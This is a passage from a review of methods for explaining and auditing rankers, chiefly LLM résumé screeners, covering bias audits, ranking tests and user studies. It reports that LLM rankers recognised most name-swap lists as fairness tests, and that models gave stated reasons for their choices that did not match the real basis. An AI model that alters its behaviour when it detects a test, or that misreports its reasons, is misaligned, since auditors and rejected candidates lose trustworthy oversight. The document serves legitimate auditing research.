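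The invented ranker also multiplies the scores of one university's graduates by 0.7. When a strong candidate from that university joined the list, only RankingSHAP gave the university a higher value than in an ordinary list. But the university's value also rose when candidates came from universities with different grading scales, because the ranker uses the university to convert grades. An auditor who sees such a rise therefore has reason to investigate, but the rise doesn't prove bias.

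A list-wise value also doesn't show the direction of the effect on any one candidate, so Kat couldn't use it to find out whether the essay helped or hurt. Ties can also make the value misleading. If the college hid all eight essay marks, six candidates would tie, and the rule that puts the earlier row first would leave the order unchanged, so tau would be 1, as if the essay didn't matter. Counting tied pairs as neither matching nor reversed gives 13/28, or 0.46.

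*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) applies the same idea to text. It treats each word as an attribute and hides it by deleting it from the query and every document. The outcome is NDCG, the measure that Yuan and colleagues used to judge surrogates. If deleting a word swaps two equally relevant documents, tau falls but NDCG stays the same. Where people haven't supplied the relevance grades that NDCG needs, the researchers suggest inferring them from the ranker's scores.

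As Heuss and colleagues define it, RankingSHAP is an ordinary Shapley calculation with tau as the outcome, so the conditions that define the Shapley value hold for tau. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that RankingSHAP violates these conditions, but their disagreement with Heuss and colleagues is about which outcome to explain.

An older method, Rank-LIME, extends LIME from single items to whole lists. Heuss and colleagues built a version for comparison that alters each document separately. It therefore produces a value for every attribute in every document, and the analyst has to average or otherwise combine these values.

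To compare the methods, Chowdhury and colleagues scored each document by adding up the values of the words it contains, sorted the documents by this score, and compared the result with the ranker's order. The table shows the average tau on a collection of web search passages for a ranker built on BERT, a small language model.

| Method | Top 10 documents | Top 100 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 0.12 | −0.12 |
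| EXS (another extension of LIME) | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Rank-LIME | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| RankSHAP | 0.59 | 0.39 |

A tau of 0.59 means that about 80 percent of pairs are in the right order, and 0.39 means about 70 percent. Random guessing would get 50 percent right. Part of the shortfall comes from using only the seven most important words, a limit the researchers set to keep explanations readable. Adding up the contributions of individual words also ignores word order and context, which a language model can use. The comparison is slightly unfair to RankingSHAP, which Heuss and colleagues tested on tables of numerical attributes instead of raw text.

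### Counterfactual edits to documents and queries

A counterfactual edit is the smallest change to a document or query that moves the document past a chosen rank. *CREDENCE* (Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive tool that finds such edits for any ranker it can query.

The user picks a document in the top k, and the program looks for the smallest set of sentences whose removal drops the document out of the top k. It tries single sentences first, then pairs, and so on, starting each round with the sentences that contain the most query words. This guarantees that the first set it finds is as small as possible, but the search can be slow. If a 20-sentence document needs five removals, the program has to test all 6,195 smaller sets first.

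In the paper's example, a user searches a collection of news articles for "covid outbreak" and finds a fake story about microchips in vaccines in third place. Removing its first and last sentences, the two that contain both query words, drops it to 11th. The program can also add words from the document to the query. Adding "5G" lifts the story to second place, and adding "5G microchip" lifts it to first, since none of the other nine results in the top ten contains those words.

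The tool can also retrieve a similar document that ranked lower. Here it finds a near copy of the story without the words "covid" and "outbreak". Using an existing document avoids the risk that an artificial edit produces a text nobody would write.

Users can write their own edits too. Replacing "covid-19" with "flu" and removing "outbreak" also moves the story from third to 11th. The edited story is ranked only against the rest of the top 11, so it could not have placed below 11th. Its rank in the full collection might be far lower.

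*Counterfactual Editing for Search Result Explanation* (2023) describes a program that explains why one result ranks above another by making small changes to the query until the lower result overtakes the higher one.

The most informative test for résumés compares edits that change the meaning with edits that don't. If a résumé drops out of the top ten when the analyst deletes "wrote SQL queries", the ranker may be responding to a missing skill. But if the résumé also drops out when the analyst replaces the phrase with "queried databases in SQL", the ranker is responding to the wording.

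### A test plan for a language-model résumé ranker

An analyst can test a résumé ranker by changing one thing at a time and ranking the same candidates again. The analyst should first rerun the ranker with nothing changed to see how much the order varies by chance.

| Test | What the analyst changes | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | How often the top k changes |
| Reorder | The order in which the résumés appear | Average rank at each position in the prompt |
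| Paraphrase | The wording of the instructions | Changes in rank for the same résumés in the same order |
| Swap names | The name on a résumé | Average rank for each group of names |
| Remove a qualification | One required skill | Whether the résumé falls, as it should |

**Repeated runs.** Language models normally choose each word partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model always choose the most likely word, so it should give the same answer every time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, treat such decisions as deterministic. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, warn that they aren't, because some companies that host models add randomness that users can't control. They can both be right, about different set-ups. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, repeated 1,264 questions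 to small open models and got the same choice every time, but an analyst using a commercial service can't assume that its answers will be as consistent.

**Order of presentation.** Several studies found that a candidate's place in the prompt matters, but they disagree about which places help. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. When the models compared two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second, by 58 percent for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When they compared four résumés in all 24 possible orders, the strongest did best when listed last. For Nemotron and DeepSeek, the stronger of two résumés won less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker one was then more likely to win, but this doesn't follow from those win rates alone, because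 the models could also declare a tie.

Vohra and Ravikiran found the opposite with five other models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The first of four applications gained 0.11 places on average. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that choices shifted further towards the start as the number of options grew, in tests with up to 160. Reversing the index numbers showed that the order itself was the main cause, not a preference for low numbers. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) also found that many recommenders do better when the matching résumé is near the start. Its remedy includes using a simpler program to move likely matches to the front. This helps if the program is right but further disadvantages anyone it underrates.

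The order in which texts are presented can outweigh their content. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models choose the better of two summaries, with no option to call them equal. Reversing the order changed the winner in 24 percent of pairs for the most consistent model and 53 percent for the least consistent, compared with the 50 percent expected from choosing at random.

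Testing every order is impractical for long lists, since even eight résumés have 40,320 possible orders. Eight orders are enough to put each résumé in every position once, and averaging the ranks then cancels most of the effect of position. Rotating the list would produce eight such orders but leave each résumé with nearly the same neighbours, so the analyst should also shuffle the list.

Mildly rewording the instructions seems to matter less. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) got similar results with three versions of its prompts. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the drop in ratings that a paraphrase seemed to cause for applications with Black names shrank from 0.32 points on a five-point scale to 0.01. The larger figure came from sampling that had given those names weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under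 the original wording, against 3.39 for those with White names.

Changing the form of the model's output matters more. After Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. But when asked for a yes-or-no decision, the model still shortlisted the résumé every time. An employer should therefore test the form of output it will use.

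### Separating chance from a real effect

Suppose an analyst has 200 lists of eight résumés and picks one résumé in each. The model ranks every list twice, first with a name typical of group A on the chosen résumé and then with a name typical of group B. In 30 lists, the chosen résumé makes the top four under only one name, 19 times with the group A name and 11 times with the group B name. Group A seems to have an advantage of 8 lists in 200, or 4 percentage points.

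The analyst then ranks every list twice without changing anything, and the chosen résumé enters or leaves the top four in 24 lists. Chance could therefore explain most of the 30 changes. But chance should help both groups equally often, so the evidence for a name effect is in the split of 19 to 11. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues use, measures how uneven the split is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|19 − 11| − 1)² / 30 = 1.6

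Here b and c are the two counts. A result above 3.84 would be significant at the 5 percent level, so this one could easily be due to chance. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven in about one of every five sets of 30 tosses. With 2,000 lists and the same proportions, the counts would be 190 and 110, and the statistic would be 20.8. The advantage would still be 4 points, but it would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

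Running the same lists more times can't replace testing more lists. Twenty runs of ten lists give 200 results, but an oddity in one list can affect 20 of them, so the analyst should average the runs within each list before comparing lists. Testing many groups and jobs also produces false alarms. Vohra and Ravikiran made 36 planned comparisons and corrected for multiple tests, because about two would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance alone.

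To check which effects their test could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps of known size to some of their rankings. They estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but couldn't distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero.

### Name-swap audits of résumé ranking

In the best-known early audit of résumé ranking, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can find the résumés closest to a job description. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models favoured female-associated names in 11.1 percent of cases. Castleman and colleagues cite the audit as evidence of bias against minority groups.

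Later studies of chatbot-style models found different results. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates each. The two candidates in a pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. Each model saw one candidate at a time and decided whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, offered an interview to only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs and to only the candidate with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's statistic is about 186, far too large for chance to explain the gap.

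None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Two favoured them weakly, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but they tested only one older model. Their yes-or-no design also can't show how candidates would fare against each other.

Castleman and colleagues had language models compare pairs of candidates directly. They wrote résumés for real job advertisements, then added or removed qualifications so that they knew which candidate was better. When the candidates differed by one qualification, GPT-5 chose correctly in 83 to 90 percent of pairs and Llama 3.3 70B in 44 to 50 percent. When they differed by three, GPT-5 chose correctly in 98 to 99 percent. In most errors, the model failed to choose a candidate rather than choosing the weaker one.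 Accuracy was about nine percentage points lower on average with real résumés from an online forum, so the results with invented résumés somewhat overstate accuracy on real ones.

They also gave the models equally qualified candidates from different groups. When the models had to choose, they selected White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference. When the models could decline to choose and the résumés mentioned things like awards for Black professionals, they unjustifiably preferred White men in 14 percent of cases, compared with an average of 24 percent for the other groups.

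Vohra and Ravikiran found no such preference. They ranked job, loan and medical triage applications in groups of four, using names as the only sign of race and gender, and none of their 36 comparisons was significant after correction. For hiring, they could rule out a penalty of more than about 0.05 places for Black names. For loans and triage, they could not rule out penalties of the size an earlier study had reported.

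Differences between the two studies may explain the disagreement. Castleman and colleagues tested older models and found them generally less even-handed when résumés stated race or gender outright than when names implied it. They also reworded the equal résumés so the models could not detect that the texts were identical.

An analyst learns almost nothing about a ranker by putting the same résumé in one list under four names. Vohra and Ravikiran's models tied all the résumés in every such list, and in every list where only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. When asked, the models described 89 percent of the lists that varied only the name as tests of fairness or bias. The researchers got usable data by mixing applications of different quality, rotating the names among them, and comparing each group's average rank across many lists. The models described only 2 percent of these mixed lists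 as bias tests.

Forbidding ties can create a misleading result. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open models on 620 résumés that differed only in a closing section on activities and interests. When the models had to choose, they mostly picked the first résumé, and one group's selection rate appeared to be 0.39 times that of the Anglo comparison group. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models tied at least 94 percent of pairs and the disparity disappeared. Scores out of 100 differed by less than 0.13 points between minority and Anglo versions.

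Even so, an employer with four interviews to offer can't leave eight candidates tied. If the tie-breaking rule favours one group, for whatever reason, that group gets more interviews. An audit should therefore run the ranker both with ties allowed and with the employer's tie-breaking rule, using balanced orders in both cases.

Removing names does not hide a candidate's background. Chen and Xiao's résumés all listed English as the only language, yet the models identified the intended background from the closing section in 76 percent of cases. They always succeeded when the clues were explicit. When the clues were faint, they succeeded in 9 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the model. The tiny differences in scores suggest that these models made little use of the information.

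Other outputs, such as salary estimates, can still show a gender gap. Keita and colleagues used five models, most of them older, to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Estimates for the male versions averaged 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher. Part of the gap came from wording the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

A single case can suggest far more bias than the average does. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of caste-associated surnames, but GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 points and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same résumé. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction. Anyone who searches thousands of scores for the largest gaps will find some by chance, so the analyst should rerun the pair many times before calling the gap discrimination.

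### Whether written reasons match the edits

A language model can write a reason for each candidate's rank, and an analyst can test that reason by editing the résumé. Castleman and colleagues saw models justify a choice between equal candidates by citing "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. Roy and colleagues asked models to mark each qualification as present or absent. When the researchers removed required qualifications, MiniMax-M3 detected the removal 26 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A model's checklist can therefore be wrong about what the résumé contains, which is a separate problem from whether the checklist explains the rank.

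The closest tests of whether a model's stated reasons affect its decisions come from tasks other than ranking. Rastogi asked small models to choose among short profiles and say what a rejected one lacked. One model said the profile of a film it had rejected didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model chose that film, but adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length didn't change its choice.

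With three models and four options, the missing fact alone changed the choice 3.57 times as often as the irrelevant sentence alone. This result did not replicate with three other models or with six options. The most reliable finding was that even an irrelevant sentence helped the rejected profile more than it helped one the model hadn't mentioned.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a similar test on matching patients to clinical trials. The researchers edited patient records so that the model's stated reasons for a rejection no longer applied. GPT-5 then reversed 59.5 percent of its rejections and GPT-4.1 reversed 65.0 percent. Some of the remaining rejections may have had other valid grounds that the model left out, which would make its stated reasons incomplete rather than false. Either way, fixing the stated problem would not have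 changed the decision for the patient.

Larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that they more often name edits that change their own classifications. In the same study, asking for a rationale first made the proposed edits look more like human reasoning but less likely to change the result. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed only the labels attached to pairs of summaries and found that the labels substantially influenced the models' judgements and explanations. Making the model record its evidence before comparing the summaries reduced this influence.

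An analyst could adapt Rastogi's design to résumés. If the stated reason for a résumé's low rank is a lack of SQL experience, the analyst adds a sentence about SQL to that résumé and ranks the list again. In separate runs, the analyst adds an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead, and tries both sentences on a résumé that the explanation didn't mention. If the SQL sentence raises the first résumé much more than the irrelevant sentence does, the stated reason probably played a part. If both raise it equally, the ranker may just rank longer résumés higher.

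## Whether people judge rankings better with these tools

An explanation can describe a ranker accurately and still not help the person who reads it. Studies of these tools measure four outcomes: whether people like the tool, understand the ranking better, find a real fault in it, and make better decisions. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next. An admissions officer could enjoy using a waterfall chart, correctly read from it that the essay lowered Kat's rank, and still not notice that Eli got the fourth interview only because of the order of the rows.

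### Liking the tool

The evidence for TRIVEA, which explains surrogate models of hidden rankers, consists of users' opinions. Yuan and colleagues showed a training video to four researchers with doctorates in computer science or engineering, let them explore the data freely, and collected their feedback through questionnaires, emails and discussions. All four were comfortable with the tool and liked being able to filter the charts. Some suggested uses in the energy sector, such as ranking buildings by efficiency. One wanted more ways to rank the attributes by importance, and another wanted to save results.

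Such feedback helps designers improve a tool, but the experts did not compare it with another tool or answer questions that had right answers. One of them could have misread an explanation, as the paper's imagined student did in choosing Brown, and the feedback might not have shown it. Yuan and colleagues left controlled studies for later. The expert sessions on Xie and colleagues' two tools for link-based rankings have the same limits.

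People may not benefit from the parts of a tool they call helpful. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested FairAware, a dashboard that shows whether a job-matching program suggests vacancies fairly to different groups. Seven of the 70 participants named its graph of links between attributes as the most helpful part. Only two of the seven used the graph for its intended task, and two others misread it in a comprehension test.

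*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which 288 people decided on loan applications. Participants found counterfactual explanations less understandable, but the explanations reduced their mental effort, particularly when the AI was right.

### Understanding the ranking

Pliatsika and colleagues tested ShaRP's explanations with questions that had correct answers. They recruited 13 people through their own institution, most of them doctoral students and postdocs in computer science. All of them saw the same ranking of computer science departments, seven with explanations of rank and six with explanations of score. Each person answered 22 questions, 12 about the ranks of single departments, six about why one department ranked above another, and four about trends across the list. The rank group got 73 percent right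 and the score group 67 percent, a difference of just over one question per person. Average confidence was 4.15 out of 5 in the rank group and 3.90 in the score group.

The study is too small to establish a difference of six points. Even if all 286 answers were independent, as if a different person had given each one, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 154 + 0.67 × 0.33 / 132) = 0.054

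This gives a 95 percent margin of about 11 points either way, so the true difference could be from 5 points in favour of score explanations to 17 in favour of rank explanations. The margin is probably wider, because some people are better at such questions than others. If answers from the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, the margin would be about 19 points.

Nobody answered the questions without seeing explanations, so the study can't show whether either kind helped. People given only a table of publication counts and ranks might have done worse than both groups, or just as well.

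The score group also expressed more distrust of the ranking, which Pliatsika and colleagues count in favour of rank explanations. But some of that distrust may have been justified. One member of the score group saw an almost imperceptible difference between two departments and kept wondering why one ranked higher. That was a good question, because the gaps in this ranking can be tiny. Georgia Tech, for example, leads Stanford by less than a tenth of a systems paper. Rank explanations aren't clearly better if they lead people to stop questioning such gaps.

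Verheyden and colleagues tested 35 human resources (HR) staff and 35 job seekers before and after they used FairAware, mostly with open questions to discourage guessing. The median score rose from 39.6 to 43.2 percent. The study had no control group, so part of that small gain could come from taking the same test twice. How well people thought they understood the dashboard correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26) and more strongly with how familiar they already were with fairness metrics (0.51). HR staff did no better than job seekers.

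Fairness metrics are easy to read backwards. FairAware defines one of its four metrics, the impact ratio, as a group's rate of suggestions divided by the rate for the most favoured group. A high ratio therefore means nearly equal treatment, but the paper's discussion describes it as a sign of unfairness, which seems to be a mistake.

### Finding a fault

In *Help or Hinder?*, Shrestha (2023) ran a larger controlled test with 200 people recruited online. Participants had to combine three teachers' rankings of the same 30 students into one consensus ranking for awarding scholarships, without favouring any of five racial groups. Half used a tool called FairFuse, and the other half used the same tool without its fairness features.

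FairFuse compares pairs of students from different groups. A group's score is the share of its pairs in which its member ranks higher, so 0.5 means equal treatment. In the order woman, man, woman, for example, each group ranks higher in one of the two mixed pairs, so both score 0.5. The group gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group scores. FairFuse displays both measures, shows how similar the rankings are, and has a slider that generates consensus rankings with a smaller gap.

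| Task or result | With fairness features | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Name a student's race | 97% | 100% |
| Compare a student's place in two rankings | 84% | 84% |
| Find the student on whom two rankings disagree most | 71% | 74% |
| Name both over-advantaged groups | 84% | 23% |
| Pick the least fair of three rankings | 83% | 40% |
| Pick the ranking that most favours white students | 97% | 81% |
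| Pick the ranking least like the consensus | 65% | 45% |
| Group gap in the final ranking (0 is equal) | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Distance from the teachers' rankings (0 is a perfect match) | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Actions taken to build the final ranking | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The two halves did about equally well on the first three tasks, which used displays found in both versions, so the later differences are unlikely to reflect ability. By FairFuse's measure, the maths ranking favoured both white and Native students. Without the fairness features, 90 percent of participants identified the Native group as favoured, but only 29 percent identified the white group. With the features, 94 percent identified the white group. Participants without the features also did little better than chance at picking the least fair of three rankings.

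These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but they probably overstate how much better people judged. FairFuse's measures defined the right answers to the fairness questions, so the half of the participants who had the features could read the answers off the screen. One person without the features worked out that all the white students were in the top half of a ranking, compared with 28.5 percent of the Black students. Comparing those shares is a sensible way to judge fairness, but it could lead to an answer that is wrong by FairFuse's measures.

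The final rankings were more equal for a similar reason, since the slider reduces the same gap that the study measured. The two versions also differed in several features, so we can't tell from the study which ones helped. Shrestha counts the smaller number of actions as a benefit, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.119).

Some FairFuse users gave right answers for the wrong reasons. When Shrestha asked which ranking was least like the consensus, most users seemed to rely on the display of group fairness instead of the display of similarity, but two rankings can have the same group gap and still put the students in very different orders.

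Other participants relied on the slider instead of their own judgment. One wrote that moving it to the maximum would make the ranking unbiased. Shrestha warns that displaying a fairness measure can lead people to trust it too much. The thesis illustrates this risk with a hypothetical manager who is awarding bonuses, sees that the human resources group ranks very high, and uses the slider to correct this. The manager then finds that the group is a single employee, whom the new ranking has moved down, and moves that person back up.

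FairAware's users looked for bias that Verheyden and colleagues had built into invented data on 10,000 candidates. Each participant chose an attribute, such as age, and named the group that fared worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 were right. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and only four named a wrong group. People who spent longer on the task did better, but this doesn't prove that more time would help, because careful people may take longer. Neither test scores nor self-rated understanding predicted success.

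The FairAware dashboard displayed a fairness score for each group, so participants could find the answer without understanding the metrics behind it. Verheyden and colleagues conclude much the same, and advise against basing decisions on a first short session. They did not test anyone without the dashboard. Participants also examined yes-or-no suggestions of vacancies, so they did not have to judge how vacancies were ordered.

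In both studies, the display pointed users to the fault. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) studied a case without that help in *All Eyes on the Ranker*. They invited 21 people to three workshops to audit a search engine for Wikipedia articles. Participants compared a keyword-matching ranker with a neural ranker that also responds to meaning, and tried extra filters and controls.

For the last task, the researchers doctored an irrelevant biography so that the neural ranker moved it from 17th place into the top five in a search for a painkiller. They showed only five results to make the biography easier to spot. Participants at first accepted the results as genuine and questioned the biography only after the facilitators prompted them several times.

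Rezk and colleagues attribute this to the trust that participants had developed in the neural ranker during earlier tasks. That is plausible, but every workshop used the same task order, so tiredness or unfamiliarity with this kind of fault could also be the cause. The interface for the last task also gave no reasons for the ranking. A tool such as CREDENCE, which finds the sentences that keep a document near the top, might have exposed the doctoring, but the workshops did not test one.

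The participants did notice problems that NDCG, a standard measure of relevance, does not capture. In a search for "famous doctor", the neural ranker scored a perfect 1 and the keyword ranker scored 0.09, but participants pointed out that the neural ranker's results were mostly men and mostly European. They also asked where the articles came from and wanted a way to report bad results. One participant compared filtering the results to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

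Rezk and colleagues argue that audits like this reveal harms that expert audits tend to miss. But they neither had experts audit the same search engine nor counted how many of the participants' concerns were justified. The workshops suggest that ordinary users raise useful questions, though the evidence is weaker that they find more faults than experts do.

### Making better decisions

Most controlled studies of decisions test AI advice on one case at a time, and their findings on explanations are mixed. In the loan experiment, people judged eight applications with no AI, with AI advice alone, or with advice and one of four kinds of explanation. Attribute-based explanations, the kind closest to LIME and ShaRP, did not make people more accurate than other forms of AI help did. Counterfactual explanations led people to follow the AI more, particularly when it was right.

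*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found clearer signs of over-reliance, which means following advice even when it is wrong. People who saw only an AI's prediction had some ability to tell whether it was right, since they followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. Explanations written by a language model made people follow the AI more, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, and accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The paper also cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations often add no benefit beyond that of the AI's prediction alone.

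*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reported a better result, with explanations increasing appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was right, people followed it 74.6 percent of the time with explanations and 69.9 percent without. They did not become measurably worse at overriding wrong advice. The gain seems to come from people accepting more good advice rather than catching more mistakes.

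This distinction matters for oversight because accuracy can improve while people catch fewer mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 80 percent of yes-or-no cases, and people follow its advice 60 percent of the time without explanations and 70 percent with them, whether the advice is right or wrong. With explanations, people's accuracy rises from 56 to 62 percent, but they catch only 30 percent of the AI's mistakes instead of 40. An employer might welcome the change, but a rejected candidate who was relying on a human check would be worse off.

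Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct a biased AI. In their experiment, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. The participants followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove the influence of people's own biases.

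In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) found that admissions officers at a selective American university were not easily swayed by which of two models' scores they saw. The models had similar accuracy, and each scored 19,545 real applications from 1 to 10. The researchers chose at random which model's score the officers saw. The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. Of these, the university admitted 4.4 percent when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. This difference could easily be due to chance (0.42 percentage points, standard error 0.33, p = 0.21). Larger disagreements between the models did not have consistently larger effects.

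The data rule out an average effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, so even a one-point effect would change an applicant's chance by about a quarter. The finding is therefore weaker evidence against smaller effects that would still matter to applicants.

It also doesn't show that the officers were checking the scores. They may have largely ignored them, or used them while disregarding small differences, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these. The university presented the scores as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and used no cut-off. An employer who reads only the top ten résumés gives a ranker much more power, because no person reviews the rest.

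Field studies that Lee and colleagues cite show that experts can reduce bias or add to it. At a child welfare agency, the gap between Black and white children in the rate of referral for investigation was 20 percent under the algorithm alone. Staff who screened calls narrowed it to 9 percent. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a bail recommendation with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

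*Better Together* (2025) is unusual in evaluating hiring decisions by their later outcomes. In two experiments, finalists chosen using reports from AI interviews passed the final interview at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than finalists chosen from résumés. The improvement came from new information about the candidates, not from explaining a ranking. For early-career technical jobs, where the paper describes résumés as a weak guide, an employer may gain more from collecting better information than from explaining a ranking of résumés.

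### The case for the tools and the case against

FairFuse provides the best case for these tools. Most people who had the ranking without fairness features missed that it favored white students, while nearly everyone who had the features noticed. Those users could read the answer off the screen, which is a fair objection, but a display is supposed to show people what they would otherwise miss. If an employer has good reasons to care about the displayed measure, noticing the disparity is useful even if users learn little about its cause.

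The disappointing results on explanations are also only indirect evidence about these tools. Most come from experiments in which people received a fixed explanation of one prediction. An analyst with LineUp or FairSight can change a weight or remove an attribute and see how the whole list changes. This may reveal problems that a fixed explanation doesn't, but none of the experiments above tested that.

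The argument against these tools is that people seem to find only the problems a display points to. FairFuse's users found the disparities it measured, but the workshop participants missed a doctored result that nothing on the screen drew attention to. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a candidate may have been rejected because of a fault that no designer anticipated, such as a wrongly recorded mark, and an overseer who has just seen a reassuring fairness score may be less inclined to look for it.

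Whoever designs a display also decides what counts as unfair. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess the fairness of a credit-rating model. The participants considered many attributes besides the legally protected ones, chose different measures for different attributes, and set stricter limits than experts usually do. Some wanted to design their own measures. The study recorded their preferences and did not test whether they could find faults, but it shows that a single fairness score can hide disagreement about what is fair.

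This evidence supports using a display to check for a disparity that someone has already decided to look for. But if a person using the display finds nothing wrong, that is little reason to treat the ranking as sound.

### A study that would settle more

A more decisive study would plant known faults in some rankings, leave others sound, and ask people to tell them apart. The researchers would know which rankings were faulty, so they could score people's answers without relying on the tool's own measures. Some of the faults should be ones the tool was not designed to show.

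| Planted fault | What a careful person could notice | Would a chart of group shares reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden penalty for one group | Its members rank below others with the same marks | Probably |
| One wrongly entered mark | A candidate ranks far from otherwise similar candidates | No |
| Weights that differ from the published formula | The scores don't match the marks | Only if groups differ on those attributes |
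| A tie-breaking rule that favours one group | Ties nearly always go the same way | Only if there are many ties near the cut-off |
| A doctored résumé | A candidate with weak qualifications ranks near the top | No |

The researchers would randomly assign people to use either the tool or a plain table they could sort and filter. Both groups should have the same data, the same formula where it is public, and the same amount of training and time. A third group could use the tool with explanations taken from a different ranker. If this group were as confident and flagged as many rankings as the group with the correct explanations, the tool's explanations would be making people more confident without helping them judge the rankings better.

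Counting false alarms is essential because someone who flags every ranking will find every fault. The invented results below show how a tool could help people find more faults but make them worse at telling faulty rankings from sound ones.

| | Plain table | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty rankings flagged | 60% | 80% |
| Sound rankings flagged | 20% | 50% |
| Difference | 40 points | 30 points |
| Flags that are correct, if one ranking in 20 is faulty | 14% | 8% |

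An organisation for which a missed fault is very harmful might still prefer the tool. But out of 1,000 rankings, the tool's users would flag 515, of which 40 would be faulty, while the plain table's users would flag 220, of which 30 would be faulty. The study should therefore report both rates and let each organisation weigh them. It should also ask people to say what is wrong and where, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as a discovery.

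The study would have to be much larger than ShaRP's but no larger than FairFuse's. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share of faults found, it would need about 384 independent answers per group. If each person judged 12 faulty rankings, and answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, it would need about 807 answers, or 68 people, per group. Because each person would also need to judge some sound rankings, several short sessions would be better than one long one. They would also show whether people improve with practice.

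The participants should be people who do this work, such as recruiters and loan officers, and the researchers should measure all four outcomes for each of them. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) offers a partial model. Its experiment had 410 HR managers compare a plain dashboard with versions that added three styles of explanation, and it distinguished how helpful the explanations seemed from whether managers understood them correctly. The researchers could also ask participants to choose whom to interview after judging each ranking, then count how many choices match those the ranking would have produced without the fault.

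Planted faults can't show how much a tool matters in daily work, where faults may be rare and people busy. That would take a field experiment, where random assignment would be just as important. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares recruitment with and without AI recommendations at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there decide for each job whether to consult the recommendations, often based on how difficult the job seems, so differences in results could come from the jobs themselves. A company could instead randomly assign jobs to recruiters with the tool or with a plain table, and have the finalists assessed by interviewers who don't know which was used. It would also need to interview a few randomly chosen candidates from lower in each list to find good candidates whom both the ranker and the recruiter had missed.

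## What overseers of hiring, lending and search rankers can obtain and use

Testing a ranker with planted faults requires its owner's consent. Most overseers can see only what a contract or a law allows, and this differs a good deal between hiring, lending and search.

### Hiring: New York's bias audits

A hiring ranker mostly determines whose application a recruiter reads. An employer that buys one rarely gets the formula, but it can normally run the program on any résumés and has its own applicants' records. It can therefore repeat runs, swap names and remove qualifications, as described earlier. But many recruiters may not know what to test. Simpson, Ermovick and Sloane (2025), in *Human Resource Management and AI*, write that recruiters feel pressure to adopt AI without knowing how it works, and that vendors don't have to back up their marketing claims with evidence.

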